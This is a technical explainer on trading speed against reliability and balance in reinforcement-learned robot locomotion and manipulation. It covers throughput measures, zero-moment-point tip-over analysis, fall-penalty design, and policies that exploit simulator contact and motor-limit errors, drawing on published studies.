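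VOLT had the fastest successful trials but the worst effective speedup. If Lee and colleagues had only divided the success rate by the average time of successful trials, VOLT would have appeared 40% better than the original policy. Its poor result may not carry over to other settings, because they had to adapt it to a different type of policy than its developers used.

Arachchige and colleagues use a measure called throughput with regret. In successes per minute, it is

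(60/N) · Σ (Sᵢ/tᵢ − (1 − Sᵢ)/t_max)

where N is the number of trials, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, tᵢ is the completion time in seconds, and t_max is the time limit. In Moon and colleagues' cup-stacking task, the score rose from 9.45 at the original pace to 16.38 at the faster pace with the same number of successes. The policy that succeeded in only 9 of 30 trials scored −1.59.

A fast but unreliable robot can still outscore a slower, reliable one on this measure. With a limit of 10 seconds, a robot that always succeeds in 6 seconds scores 10. One that succeeds in 3 seconds scores higher if it succeeds in more than 62% of its trials. Moon and colleagues' highest score for stacking cups was 16.84, from a setting that took 3.25 seconds and succeeded 28 times. The setting that took 3.50 seconds and succeeded 29 times scored lower.

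Chen works out how much success a robot can lose before extra speed stops paying. The measure is throughput, the number of successes divided by the total time of all attempts. The sped-up robot comes out ahead only if its success rate exceeds

P* = P₁·T_f / (T₁ + P₁·(T_f − T_s))

Here P₁ is the success rate at normal speed, and T₁ is the average time of an attempt at that speed. After the speed-up, T_s is the average time of a successful attempt, and T_f is the average time of a failed one.

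Suppose a robot succeeds 95% of the time at normal speed, with each success taking 10 seconds and each failure using up a 40-second limit. If doubling the speed cuts a success to 5 seconds, the robot must succeed at least 85% of the time to match the number of successes per hour it had at normal speed. If each failure also breaks a glass that takes 200 seconds to clean up, the minimum rises to 93%. The published measures count only the time a failure takes, or the time up to the limit, so they don't distinguish a failure that breaks a glass from one that damages nothing.

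In one of Chen's simulated tests, raising the speed by 50% increased throughput from 8.30 to 10.48 successes per 1,000 steps. At double speed, the success rate fell to 83%, just below the break-even rate of 84.1%, and throughput dropped to 8.02.

A time limit can also make a faster policy look more capable than it is. Moon and colleagues tested policies on 120 simulated tasks and counted any attempt that ran out of time as a failure. Speeding up the original policy uniformly by a factor of 1.9 raised its success rate from 46.2% to 53.3%. To separate this effect from that of better timing, they compared policies at similar speeds. They also measured the hand's peak speed and two aspects of smoothness.

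| Timing | Speed-up | Success rate | Throughput with regret, per minute | Peak speed | Jerk | Spectral arc length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 46.2% | 1.45 | 0.30 m/s | 0.31 | −3.62 |
| Uniform | 1.90 | 53.3% | 3.55 | 0.52 m/s | 1.23 | −3.87 |
| Speed prior | 2.00 | 57.7% | 4.39 | 0.44 m/s | 0.83 | −3.14 |
| Uniform | 2.48 | 53.0% | 3.86 | 0.69 m/s | 2.41 | −4.11 |
| Speed prior | 2.38 | 60.8% | 5.16 | 0.52 m/s | 1.16 | −3.26 |

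The table gives the squared jerk, summed over the movement, in thousands of m²/s⁵. Spectral arc length breaks the hand's speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve. Stops and starts make the curve longer. The value is negative, so a number closer to zero means smoother motion.

At about 2.4 times the original speed, the speed prior produced less than half the jerk of uniform acceleration and a 24% lower peak speed. Its motion was also smoother than the original policy's, as measured by spectral arc length, because the new timing removed hesitations.

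However, smoother motion isn't necessarily gentler. Spectral arc length ignores the overall magnitude of the speed, so a smooth, fast swing can score as well as a smooth, slow one. The peak speed with the prior was still 0.52 m/s, versus 0.30 m/s for the original policy. Since impact force is proportional to speed, a collision at that peak would have 73% more force.

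## How fast motion tips a robot over

When a robot arm speeds up or slows down, it pushes back on whatever carries it, even if the hand touches nothing. A factory arm's bolts transfer that push to the floor. A mobile robot can resist it only with its weight and the width of its base, so a hard enough push tips it over. Rewarding speed alone gives no credit for staying well balanced, so training tends to produce faster motions that leave the robot closer to tipping.

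### The support area and the zero-moment point

A robot's support area is the ground that a rubber band would enclose if stretched around all the points where the robot touches the ground. For a robot on four wheels, it is roughly the rectangle between the wheels. A robot at rest stays upright as long as its centre of mass is above this area.

For a moving robot, engineers check the zero-moment point (ZMP) instead. This is the point on the ground about which gravity and the robot's accelerations, taken together, have no tipping effect. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid Whole-Body Locomotion on Narrow Terrain via Dynamic Balance and Reinforcement Learning*, derive its position from the laws of motion. On level ground, if nothing accelerates vertically and the rotation of individual parts is small, the result is

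x_ZMP = x_c − Σ mᵢ·zᵢ·aᵢ / (M·g)

Here x_c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, M is the total mass and g is gravity. Part i of the robot has mass mᵢ, height zᵢ and horizontal acceleration aᵢ. The ZMP moves backwards when a part accelerates forwards, and forwards when the part brakes. The effect is proportional to the part's height, so a load held high shifts the ZMP more than the same load held low.

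While the ZMP stays inside the support area, the ground can hold the robot level. When the calculated ZMP falls outside that area, the robot starts to rotate about the edge that the point has crossed.

### The same braking in two poses

A 60 kg wheeled robot, for example, might have 10 kg of arm and load at a height of 1.2 m, with the front edge of its support area 0.25 m from its centre. When the load is over the centre, the robot's weight resists tipping about that edge with a moment of 60 × 9.81 × 0.25, or 147 N·m. Braking the arm and load during an outward reach with deceleration *a* produces an opposing moment of 10 × 1.2 × *a*, so the robot starts to tip when *a* reaches about 12.3 m/s².

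If the load is 0.5 m in front of the centre, the combined centre of mass moves 8.3 cm forwards. The resisting moment falls to 98 N·m, and the robot starts to tip at about 8.2 m/s².

Suppose a policy always brakes at 10 m/s², the limit in the earlier one-metre move. When the load is over the centre, the ZMP is 20 cm in front of the centre and all the wheels stay on the floor. Holding the load out moves the ZMP to 29 cm, and the rear wheels lift. Pulling an outstretched arm back in has the same effect as braking an outward reach, because both accelerate the load towards the robot.

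Some rewards encourage this combination. *FastGrasp* (2026) trains a mobile robot to grasp objects quickly, and rewards it for the horizontal distance between its hand and the base of its arm and for fast arm motion near the target. A robot with a heavy, wide base may stay upright with both, but on the 60 kg robot each would reduce the margin against tipping.

A robot whose wheels lift does not always fall. *Stability Constrained Mobile Manipulation Planning on Rough Terrain* (2021) points out that a zero moment point outside the support area marks the start of a roll, which may stop before the robot tips over. If the arm reaches 0.5 m and brakes over the second half, the braking lasts only 0.22 s. With a moment of inertia of 30 kg·m² about the front edge, the robot leans by about half a degree and settles back.

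Braking the base is more dangerous because it slows all 60 kg at once and lasts longer. If the combined centre of mass is 0.5 m above the floor, the robot starts to tip at 4.9 m/s² with the load over the centre and at 3.3 m/s² with the load held out. If it brakes from 2 m/s at 4.5 m/s², the wheels stay down with the load over the centre, but with the load held out, the robot is still rotating forwards fast enough to fall over when the base stops. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the wheels would skid at 2.9 m/s² and the robot would stay upright, so a policy that seems stable on one floor can tip the robot over on another with better grip.

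Engineers also use tip-over measures other than the ZMP. *Analytic Solutions for Wheeled Mobile Manipulator Supporting Forces* (2022) cites a finding that the ZMP is less sensitive than two of them on certain mobile manipulators. A machine can also balance outside its normal support area. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), a wheeled loader learned to swing up and balance on its two front wheels.

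### Why running leaves less room for error

The support area of a wheeled base stays nearly constant, while a legged robot's changes with every step. When a four-legged robot trots, two diagonal feet carry it at a time, and the area shrinks to a narrow strip. During a flight phase, when every foot is off the ground, the robot has no support area.

A robot in flight cannot push on the ground to correct its balance. If its body is pitching forwards at 1 radian per second at take-off, it pitches about 6° further during a 0.1 s flight, unless it swings its limbs to counter the rotation.

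A foot can also slip if the sideways force on it reaches the friction coefficient times the force pressing it down. Faster changes of speed need larger sideways forces, which bring the feet closer to this limit. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, by Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), a test suite for walking policies measures how much of the limit each foot leaves unused and gives more weight to the feet that carry more load.

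Higher speed also makes it harder to recover from a trip. If a walking robot is modelled simply as a mass on a weightless leg, it can stop in one step only if its foot lands v·√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where v is its speed and h is the height of that centre. For a humanoid with h = 0.9 m, the distance is 0.30 m at 1 m/s and 0.91 m at 3 m/s. Its leg can't reach 0.91 m ahead, so at 3 m/s it needs several well-placed steps in a row to stop. If its policy runs 50 times a second, it also travels 6 cm between commands at 3 m/s, instead of 2 cm at 1 m/s.

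### Reward terms that protect balance

Most walking rewards penalize the motions that come before a fall. The examples below come from Wu and colleagues' four-legged robot and from *SKATER* (Gu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which trained a humanoid to move on inline skates.

| Penalty on | Measured as | Weight | Source | Example of the charge per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Squared horizontal part of the gravity direction, as sensed by the body | 2.0 | Gu and colleagues | 0.06 at 10° |
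| Roll and pitch rate | Sum of the two squared rates | 0.05 | Gu and colleagues | 0.05 at 1 rad/s |
| Vertical velocity | Squared vertical speed of the body | 2.0 | Wu and colleagues | 0.5 at 0.5 m/s |
| Slip | Squared sideways speed of each wheel on the ground | 0.1 | Gu and colleagues | 0.03 with all eight wheels at 0.2 m/s |
| Body height | Squared distance from a reference height | 2.0 | Gu and colleagues | 0.005 at 5 cm |

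The skating robot receives a reward of up to 1.8 per step for following a speed command. At these weights, a 10° lean lowers the reward about as much as a speed error of 0.09 m/s, so the robot gains reward by leaning that far whenever doing so reduces the speed error by more than that.

The penalty on vertical velocity also limits running. A robot that leaves the ground at 0.5 m/s stays in the air for about 0.1 s and receives a penalty of 0.5 at take-off. *Learning Humanoid Locomotion with World Model Reconstruction* (2025) goes further and penalizes its humanoid for being airborne, which discourages running altogether. The paper also penalizes sliding feet and the sideways foot forces that indicate a stumble.

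Xie and colleagues reward their humanoid directly for balance. The reward is exp(−d/0.05), where d is the distance in metres between the zero-moment point (ZMP) and the centre of the supporting feet, with an adjustment for uneven ground. It is 1 when the two points coincide, 0.37 when they are 5 cm apart and 0.14 at 10 cm. Computing it requires contact information that only the simulator has, but the reward is used only in training.

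A tilt threshold is simpler, but it doesn't discourage leaning within the limit. The widely used simulated humanoid task reproduced in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) gives a fixed bonus while the body is within about 22° of vertical, so a robot leaning 20° gets the same bonus as an upright one.

### When falling late pays

Designers also discourage falls directly in three ways. A fall penalty subtracts a fixed amount of reward when the robot falls. A survival bonus adds a little reward for every time step the robot stays up. Termination ends the episode when the robot falls, so it can't earn any more reward in that episode.

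Ending an episode when the robot falls encourages falling if penalties outweigh rewards, as with the robot that drives into a wall to stop a time penalty. In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) trained a 12 kg four-legged robot partly on the hardware. They avoided this problem by raising any negative total reward for a step to zero. The drawback is that once a step's total reaches zero, leaning further adds no penalty in that step.

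A robot can score higher by running fast and falling late, even if it earns reward at every step. Suppose it earns 1 point per metre in a 20-second episode. It scores 40 points by running steadily at 2 m/s, but 54 by running at 3 m/s and falling after 18 seconds. With no penalty for falling or bonus for staying upright, the faster run scores higher if it lasts more than 13.3 seconds.

A fall penalty of more than 14 points would reverse the order. A survival bonus of more than 7 points per second could do the same, but that is more than twice what the robot earns by running at 3 m/s. With a bonus that large, standing still would earn nearly as much as running.

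Discounting can make the penalty for a late fall almost negligible. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a penalty 18 seconds away has about 1/8,500 of its full value.

| Discounting | When the robot falls | Penalty needed to make the steady run better |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always at 18 s | 14 points |
| 0.99 per step | Always at 18 s | About 17,000 points |
| 0.99 per step | At random, after 18 s on average | About 14 points |

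The last row assumes an episode with no time limit. The penalty works there because the robot always has some chance of falling soon. A fall that builds up slowly, such as from a sway that grows with every stride, is closer to the second row. Training also evaluates actions later in the episode, when the fall is near, so the penalty still discourages what the robot does in the last few seconds, but it has little effect on a pace the robot chose long before.

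Designers also choose what counts as a fall. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) ends an episode when the contact force on the humanoid's torso exceeds 1 N. The loader's two-wheeled balancing task ends with zero reward if the bucket touches the ground or the machine pitches too far from its balancing point.

Strict termination also prevents a robot from learning to get up. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) trains a humanoid to copy martial-arts movements and recover from falls. When the robot started from random fallen positions with no grace period, every episode ended after one step. With a 3-second grace period, the robot lasted those 3 seconds but neither stood up nor followed the movement. It learned to do both once the reward also covered body height and orientation, although training took about 16,000 iterations, compared with 2,500 for the movement alone. Without the orientation reward, training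 collapsed after about 5,000 iterations.

### Training with and without balance terms

Gu and colleagues ran the clearest test of what balance terms do, using their skating humanoid, which is 1.40 m tall and weighs 38 kg. They removed one part of the reward at a time and trained each version five times. They then tested every policy in simulation on 18 combinations of speed and turning rate, with 100 episodes per combination, for a total of 9,000 episodes per version.

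| Reward | Episodes with a fall | Episodes without a fall, hardest command | Forward speed error | Energy per metre, relative to the full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 5.4% | 64.8% | 0.236 m/s | 1.00 |
| ZMP reward removed | 12.8% | 26.4% | 0.196 m/s | 0.72 |
| ZMP margin term removed | 10.0% | 0% | 0.241 m/s | 0.80 |
| Foot-distance term removed | 13.8% | 0% | 0.273 m/s | 1.35 |
| Left-right symmetry term removed | 0.8% | 93.0% | 0.257 m/s | 1.23 |

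Without the ZMP reward, the robot followed speed commands more accurately and used less energy, but it fell more than twice as often. An engineer who looked only at speed and energy would have chosen that version. The robot also lifted its feet to step, which broke the continuous rolling contact that Gu and colleagues wanted.

The average fall rate greatly understates the danger. Removing the zero-moment point (ZMP) margin term from the reward raised the average from 5.4% to 10.0%, but under the hardest command the robot fell in every episode.

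Without the symmetry term, the robot fell least often because it shuffled with its feet close to the ground, but it turned less accurately and used more energy. Selecting gaits by fall rate alone would therefore have favoured an undesirable one.

With the full reward, the real robot averaged 2.99 m/s in five runs over a 9 m stretch. It also completed all 10 runs on each of three surfaces. Gu and colleagues report only simulation results for the versions with missing reward terms, so the effect of those terms on real falls remains untested.

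Xie and colleagues compared policies with and without their ZMP reward on a simulated full-size humanoid, the Unitree H1-2. They trained each version three times and ran 100 episodes per setting on narrow flat paths, slopes and stairs. The ZMP reward raised the success rate in most settings. At one slope, the policy without it did better than on gentler slopes, perhaps because it had overfitted to that gradient. In one illustrated run, a sideways push of 0.6 m/s knocked over the robot trained without the ZMP reward but not the one trained with it. The robot walked at only 0.3 m/s in these tests, so they show that the reward helps with balance but not how much it limits speed.

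Moving the arms also helps a robot stay upright. On a flat path 25 cm wide with random pushes, Xie and colleagues' simulated robot succeeded in 90% of episodes when it could move its upper body and in none when its upper body was fixed. *Learning Humanoid Arm Motion via Centroidal Momentum Regularized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a success rate about 23% higher under pushes when the arms could swing. Penalizing arm movement to make the motion neater or save energy can therefore make a robot easier to knock over.

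In *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots*, Jetti, Khayyat and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to push boxes and cylinders. One reward term encourages the robot to move the object at a speed proportional to the object's distance from the goal, up to 0.75 m/s, so the robot learned to slow the object gradually during the push.

Jetti and colleagues also reward the robot for moving in the direction its body faces, and they found that this made it more stable. Rewarding speed therefore doesn't always make a robot less stable. In simulation, their policy succeeded in 93.3% of attempts, compared with 83.5% for a method that sent speed commands to a separate walking policy, and it took less than 40% as long.

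Bohlinger and colleagues used a reward closer to pure speed. In one task, it was mainly forward speed minus sideways speed, with penalties for tilt, turning and torque. They compared a policy that set the joint angles directly with one that adjusted a built-in trot. In simulation, the direct policy reached 1.5 m/s and fell several times during training, while the trotting one reached about 0.75 m/s and never fell.

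On the real robot, the order reversed and the trotting policy fell more often than the direct policy. After about eight minutes of movement in an office, the direct policy had reached 0.85 m/s with 15 falls, and the trotting policy 0.3 m/s with 38. Bohlinger and colleagues attribute many of the trotting robot's falls to a safety system that activated when its joints neared their limits. On cobblestones, the direct policy at first learned to fall backwards to avoid tipping forwards. The fall counts come from training, when the robot is still experimenting, so they do not measure how often a finished policy falls.

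They also tested the penalties separately in simulation, with the robot following a fixed target speed. Adding the penalties halved falls during training without reducing the speed. Balance penalties may therefore reduce performance only slightly when the robot can move faster than the task requires, even though they made the skating robot less accurate.

### Sagging bodies and splayed legs

A fast robot can stay upright while moving in a way that leaves it close to falling. Wu and colleagues trained a Unitree Go2 to run at up to 4 m/s and saw two such faults during fast running, with the body sagging towards the ground and the thighs spreading outwards.

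The small size of the usual height penalty helps explain the sagging. At the weight in the table above, a body 5 cm too low loses 0.005 per step, which a tiny improvement in speed tracking can offset. A sagging body leaves the legs less room to absorb a landing and brings the belly closer to obstacles. Wu and colleagues reduced the sagging by raising the weight on body height. They also lowered the reference height from 0.38 to 0.33 m for fast running, because a lower centre of mass is more stable, but the reward still kept the robot from sinking further.

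Spreading the legs widens the support area, which helps a robot that is standing still. In a run, each foot also pushes upward on one side of the centre of mass, which rolls the body. A foot that lands 15 cm to the side has three times the rolling effect of one that lands 5 cm to the side. To keep the thighs close together, Wu and colleagues penalized hip angles that differed from the default pose. For fast running, they also penalized differences between the left and right hips. This penalty applied mainly when the robot was commanded to move straight forward or backward.

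The trained robot ran with its feet close together, although the reward had no term for a narrow gait. It reached 4.01 m/s on an 8 m indoor runway, with brief flight phases. Wu and colleagues associate the narrow gait with less sideways sway. They describe the two faults and their remedies as observations and don't give fall counts with and without each reward term, so the evidence is weaker than for the skating robot.

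When Wu and colleagues trained the robot on the full range of speed commands up to 1 m/s from the start, it often leapt or moved its legs very rapidly. Starting with slow commands and widening the range later gave steadier gaits.

### An arm on a legged robot

Mounting an arm on a legged robot combines both problems, because the arm pushes on a base whose support area changes at every step. The legs can tilt the body so that the hand reaches further, but this moves the centre of mass towards the edge of the support area.

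*Learning Dynamic Pick-and-Place for a Legged Manipulator* (2026) prepares the legs for arm movement by applying the forces and torques of random arm motions to the base during training. In these motions, each arm joint either turns at a constant speed or speeds up and slows down at a steady rate. Earlier methods assumed that the hand moved at a constant speed, which leaves out most of the braking force that tipped the wheeled robot in the example.

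*FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai and colleagues, 2026) limits how far a Go2 robot with an arm can lean when the arm's controller requests a tilt. A small network adjusts the requested tilt before it reaches the legs, keeping it within about 17° of pitch and 11° of roll. If a leg motor is failing, the network also keeps the body from leaning towards that leg.

In 1,000 randomised simulated trials, the robot walked at 0.4 m/s and then reached for targets with one leg motor weakened. When the motor was only partly weakened, the robot stayed up in 91.8% of trials with the network and 90.2% without it, on average over six joints. When the motor gave no torque, it stayed up in 80.8% and 70.3%. Limiting the lean did not shrink the space the arm could reach. With no torque, that space grew from 0.59 to 0.66 m³ because the robot fell less often, and it can't reach targets after a fall.

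## Speeds that exist only in the simulator

Most of the fall rates above for legged robots come from simulation, as does most of the training. A simulator only approximates contact, friction and motors, so a policy can make the simulated robot run faster than the real one could. Rewarding speed makes this more likely, because the policy receives more reward whenever an error in the simulated physics makes the robot faster.

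### How an error becomes speed

Simulators advance time in small steps. At 200 steps a second, a foot coming down at 2 m/s moves 1 cm per step, so it can be up to 1 cm inside the ground before the simulator registers the contact. Suppose the simulator treats the ground as a spring with a stiffness of 40,000 N/m, the value used earlier for a robot hand hitting a hard surface. That spring stores 2 J when compressed by 1 cm. The foot did no work to compress it, so the simulator has created this energy, and the spring then pushes the foot back up. A gait with 16 footfalls a second could gain as much as 32 W this way. Good simulators reduce such errors, but no contact model is exact.

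Motors are another source of error. Many robot models list one maximum torque and one maximum speed for each joint. A simulator that uses only these numbers lets the joint apply full torque at full speed, which no electric motor can do.

Simulator errors don't average out over training, because the policy learns to repeat motions that the errors make faster and avoid motions that they make slower. The incentive to exploit these errors is strongest when the reward is proportional to speed, since that reward never levels off.

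Domain randomisation removes some of these errors. Suppose a trick raises the robot's speed from 4 to 7 m/s at one in five of the friction values used in training, but makes it fall immediately at the others. The average speed drops to 1.4 m/s, so training discards the trick. But a trick that depends on an error in every version of the simulator, such as a missing motor limit, works at every friction value, so training keeps it.

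### A cap on the reward for progress

Bellegarda and Nguyen (2021), in *Robust High-speed Running for Quadruped Robots via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated 12 kg four-legged robot, based on the Unitree A1, to run as fast as possible. At each step, the reward was

2·min(Δx, 0.06) − 0.008·E + 0.01

Here Δx is how far the body moved forward, in metres, and E is the mechanical energy from the motors, in joules. The last number is a small survival bonus. A fall ended the episode with a penalty of 10.

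The policy ran 100 times a second, so the cap of 0.06 m per step is 6 m/s. Up to that speed, each additional metre per second adds 0.02 to the reward at each step. Running faster than that adds nothing and usually takes more energy. Bellegarda and Nguyen added the cap because the robot otherwise reached unrealistic speeds, even with domain randomisation. They thought it was probably exploiting the simulator, though they don't report how fast it ran without the cap.

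The energy penalty could not have solved this problem by itself, because it applies to work done by the motors and not to energy that the simulator creates at a contact. Raising the penalty would increase the advantage of using that energy instead of motor power.

A cap also requires the engineer to guess a plausible top speed. Unitree gave 3.3 m/s as the A1's maximum, so a cap of 6 m/s was generous. The trained robot galloped at 6 m/s in PyBullet, the simulator used for training. In Gazebo, a second simulator, it covered an average of 78.9 m in 20 seconds. That is just under 4 m/s including the start, about a third slower than in PyBullet, even before any test on a real robot.

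Bellegarda and Nguyen also varied how much they randomised during training. They ran each policy ten times in Gazebo and counted a run as successful if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds.

| Settings varied in training | Average distance in Gazebo | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 2 m | 0 of 10 |
| Friction | 5 m | 0 of 10 |
| Friction and added load | 7 m | 0 of 10 |
| Friction and body masses by up to 10% | 5 m | 0 of 10 |
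| Friction and body masses by up to 20% | 4 m | 0 of 10 |
| Friction, added load and body masses by up to 10% | 14 m | 0 of 10 |
| Friction, added load and body masses by up to 20% | 78.9 m | 10 of 10 |

The load added in training could reach 15 kg, more than the robot's own mass. In Gazebo, the robot had its standard mass and carried nothing, so the falls came from differences between the two simulators, not from an unusually heavy load. Training on many masses and loads apparently gave the policy enough margin to cope with differences that nobody had deliberately varied.

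The jump from 14 to 78.9 m is hard to explain in detail. Widening the range of masses from 10% to 20% increased the distance when the load also varied, but not when the load was fixed. Each row seems to come from a single trained policy, so another training run might give different distances.

These policies chose foot positions. Bellegarda and Nguyen also trained policies that set joint angles directly, with the same reward and randomisation. In PyBullet, the joint-angle policies ran just as fast, but almost all of them held one or both rear legs out behind the body, apparently for balance. In Gazebo, the best results for ten controller settings ranged from 0 to 9 successes in 10 runs, with average distances of 11 to 59 m. Restricting the joints to the range that the foot-position policies used did not eliminate the odd gait.

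Bellegarda and Nguyen suspected that these policies, too, were exploiting the simulator. If so, the cap could not have prevented it. The cap removes the reward for exceeding 6 m/s, but a policy can still earn reward by exploiting simulator errors to reach that speed. They did not test the policies on a real robot, so they would not have detected errors that PyBullet and Gazebo share.

### Limiting a simulated motor to what a real one can do

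Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, corrected one particular error, the impossible motor torque. Their robot was the KAIST Hound, a 45 kg four-legged machine built for running. They began with the voltage a motor needs to produce a torque τ while turning at a speed ω:

V = (R/K_t)·τ + ω/K_v

R is the resistance of the windings, K_t is the torque per ampere and K_v is the speed per volt. The first term is the voltage that drives current through the windings. The second is the voltage that the spinning motor generates against the battery. Since the battery can supply no more than V_bus in either direction, the largest torque available for speeding up is

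τ_max = (K_t/R)·(V_bus − ω/K_v)

The voltage limit on torque falls linearly with motor speed and reaches zero at K_v·V_bus. In braking, torque and speed have opposite signs, so the motor's own voltage adds to the battery's and the limit is higher. A separate peak torque limit keeps the windings from burning out. Together these limits define the motor's operating region, which an engineer can calculate from its specification sheet.

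During training, Shin and colleagues converted every joint torque command into motor torque, clipped it to the motor's operating region and converted it back. The conversion had to account for the Hound's gearing, in which turning the hip also turns part of the knee's gearbox.

With clipping, a command for an impossible torque gave the robot no extra push, but it could still incur a smoothness penalty because reaching such a torque usually takes a sudden change in the command. Training therefore discouraged these commands, and the policy issued them less often than one trained without clipping.

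Shin and colleagues then ran the real Hound on a treadmill, raising the speed in steps of 0.5 m/s. A speed counted if the robot held it for 10 seconds.

| Version | Fastest speed on the treadmill |
|---|---|
| Complete method | 6.5 m/s |
| Without the gait reward | 6.0 m/s |
| With the original, heavier feet | 5.5 m/s |
| Without motor limits in training | 4.5 m/s |

The policy trained without motor limits also reached 6.5 m/s in simulation, but the real robot fell at 5 m/s, so at least 1.5 m/s of the simulated speed did not transfer. Rewards written by language models can also produce robots that run fast only in simulation.

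This error would have been easy to miss in low-speed tests. When Shin and colleagues applied the motor limits to the same policy in simulation, it performed as well as before at speeds below 3 m/s, because it wasn't using torques beyond those limits. Its performance began to drop at about 4 m/s and dropped further as the robot ran faster.

Without the gait reward, the robot put more of the work on one side of its body, and the first motor to reach its maximum limited the robot's speed. The reward adds 1.2 per step when one diagonal pair of feet is on the ground and the other is in the air, which spreads the work more evenly.

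Shin and colleagues also encountered a policy that ran too slowly instead of too fast. As the Hound ran faster, its penalties for torque and joint speed grew, and the policy increasingly stopped following its speed command. The shape of the speed reward helps explain this. The reward is 6·exp(−e²), where e is the velocity error in metres per second, so a robot running 2 m/s too slowly receives only 0.11. Slowing down further loses little reward and reduces the penalties. They responded by gradually raising the weights on following commands during training.

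Outdoors, the Hound ran 100 m in 19.87 seconds and completed all nine attempts without falling. Its estimated top speed there was 5.9 m/s. Shin and colleagues suspect that the soft track slowed it down. The motor limits don't correct an error in how the simulator models the ground.

### Fitting a simulator to a real Spot

A robot's specification sheet leaves out some of what slows it down. Miller, Yu and colleagues (*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, 2025) noticed this when they first ran learned policies on Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The motors produced less torque than expected, the legs swung forward too slowly, and the joints overshot their targets. They chose to correct eight simulator settings: hip friction, knee friction, and six numbers describing how the torque limit depends on speed.

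They put the real Spot through four sequences of commands, five times each, and recorded its joint angles, joint speeds and policy outputs. A search program then tried about 1,000 combinations of settings to find one that made a simulated Spot produce similar data. The program compared the overall distribution of the recorded values, because a small difference early in a run soon grows into a large one, which makes a moment-by-moment comparison of little use.

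In the fitted model, the joint can use its full torque of 97 N·m up to about 9.5 rad/s. Above that speed, the torque limit declines, reaching zero at 25 rad/s. If the decline is linear, about 31 N·m remains at 20 rad/s, and the joint's power peaks at about 980 W. A simulator that allowed full torque up to 25 rad/s would let the joint deliver 2,400 W.

Miller and colleagues retrained the policy in the fitted simulator with only minor changes to the reward weights. On an outdoor running track, Spot then sustained 5.2 m/s, compared with 3.7 m/s for the baseline policy trained without the fitted settings. Boston Dynamics' standard controller reaches 1.6 m/s, but the baseline is a better comparison for judging what the fitted simulator contributed, because the commercial controller probably wasn't designed mainly for top speed.

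The Spot result also shows that correcting a simulator can make a real robot faster. Bellegarda and Nguyen's cap limited a simulated speed that was too high. Spot's baseline policy lost speed on the real robot because it had learned movements that the motors could not reproduce.

Miller and colleagues still randomised the ground friction, terrain and body mass, and pushed the simulated robot at random, but they left the fitted joint friction and torque limits fixed. They note that domain randomisation can make a policy slower or less precise, since it has to work under conditions the real robot may never meet. Measuring a setting avoids that problem, but only if someone thinks to measure it. The team's model left out limits on how the robot distributes electrical power among its motors, and both policies still swung the legs more slowly on the real robot than in simulation.

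Spot's reward covered much more than speed. It increased when the robot followed speed commands of up to 5.5 m/s and kept a regular gait, and it decreased with foot impact, slipping, joint torque, joint acceleration and sudden changes in command.

### The fastest running of 2026

The fastest times of 2026 come from races. *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (Xinhua, 2026) reports a time of 9.39 seconds at the opening of the World Humanoid Robot Games in August. *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports a faster time from the same month. Both beat Usain Bolt's 9.58 seconds. But a race time doesn't show what reward a robot trained on or how accurate its simulator was.

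BP2, a 36 kg four-legged robot, appears to have the fastest learned running for which training details are published. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports measured speeds of 10.74 m/s outdoors and 13.2 m/s on a treadmill. The team first trained the policy to imitate a reference gait, then gave more weight to following speed commands. The reward also favours low torque, low power and smooth commands, and it subtracts 1 if the robot ends in a failure state. It has no term for how hard the feet hit the ground.

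Tao and colleagues applied a torque-speed limit when they calculated efficient gaits and chose the robot's gears, leg length and springs. They do not mention such a limit when they describe the reinforcement learning. In the outdoor runs, the real motors stayed within their rated operating regions.

A surprising speed in simulation can be real, and an engineer needs to test it on hardware to find out. At 10 m/s, the calculated torque needed to reverse the swing of a thigh is about 250 N·m at the hip, 2.5 times the motor's peak torque. Much of this comes from the motion of the other limbs, which push on the thigh through the body. The outdoor runs support the calculation, even though the torque looks like a simulator error.

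Even a speed confirmed on hardware may not last. On the treadmill, BP2 stayed above 10 m/s for 86 seconds while its hottest hip joint warmed by about 1.8 °C a second, a rate that would add about 155 °C over that time. Motors produce less torque as they heat up, until the robot can no longer keep up the gait. A simulator with fixed torque limits would let BP2 run at that speed indefinitely.

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast humanoid runner in unusual detail. The robot is 1.8 m tall, and a version lightened to 60 kg ran 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. *SPRINT* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a peak of 6 m/s for a learned policy on the smaller Unitree G1.

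The sprinting humanoid's reward gives a weight of 5 to matching the commanded velocity, 3 to running in the right direction and 2 to a bonus for forward speed. It penalizes high contact forces at the feet, sliding, motor power, abrupt commands and torque above 90% of a joint's limit, and includes balance terms similar to those for other walking robots. The robot also gets a separate style reward for resembling recorded human motion. The simulated motors respond with a random delay of up to 20 ms, the joints have friction, and training varies the motor settings, the robot's mass and the ground friction.

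At top speed, the hip and knee joints that drive the stride reached about 99% of their torque limits. When Huang and colleagues relaxed those limits in simulation, the robot ran faster. An engineer who set the simulated limits too high would therefore get a simulated robot that ran faster than the real one could. The team also needed the energy penalty to keep joint power within what the motors could supply. At still higher speeds, the robot lowered its body and exaggerated its arm swing, which they describe as "hardware-exploiting postures".

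Running this close to the limits leaves little torque for recovering from a push. In simulation, Huang and colleagues pushed the robot by abruptly changing its velocity by 1 m/s. It always recovered when running at 5.5 m/s, but at 6.5 m/s it recovered from 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones, with 50 trials of each.

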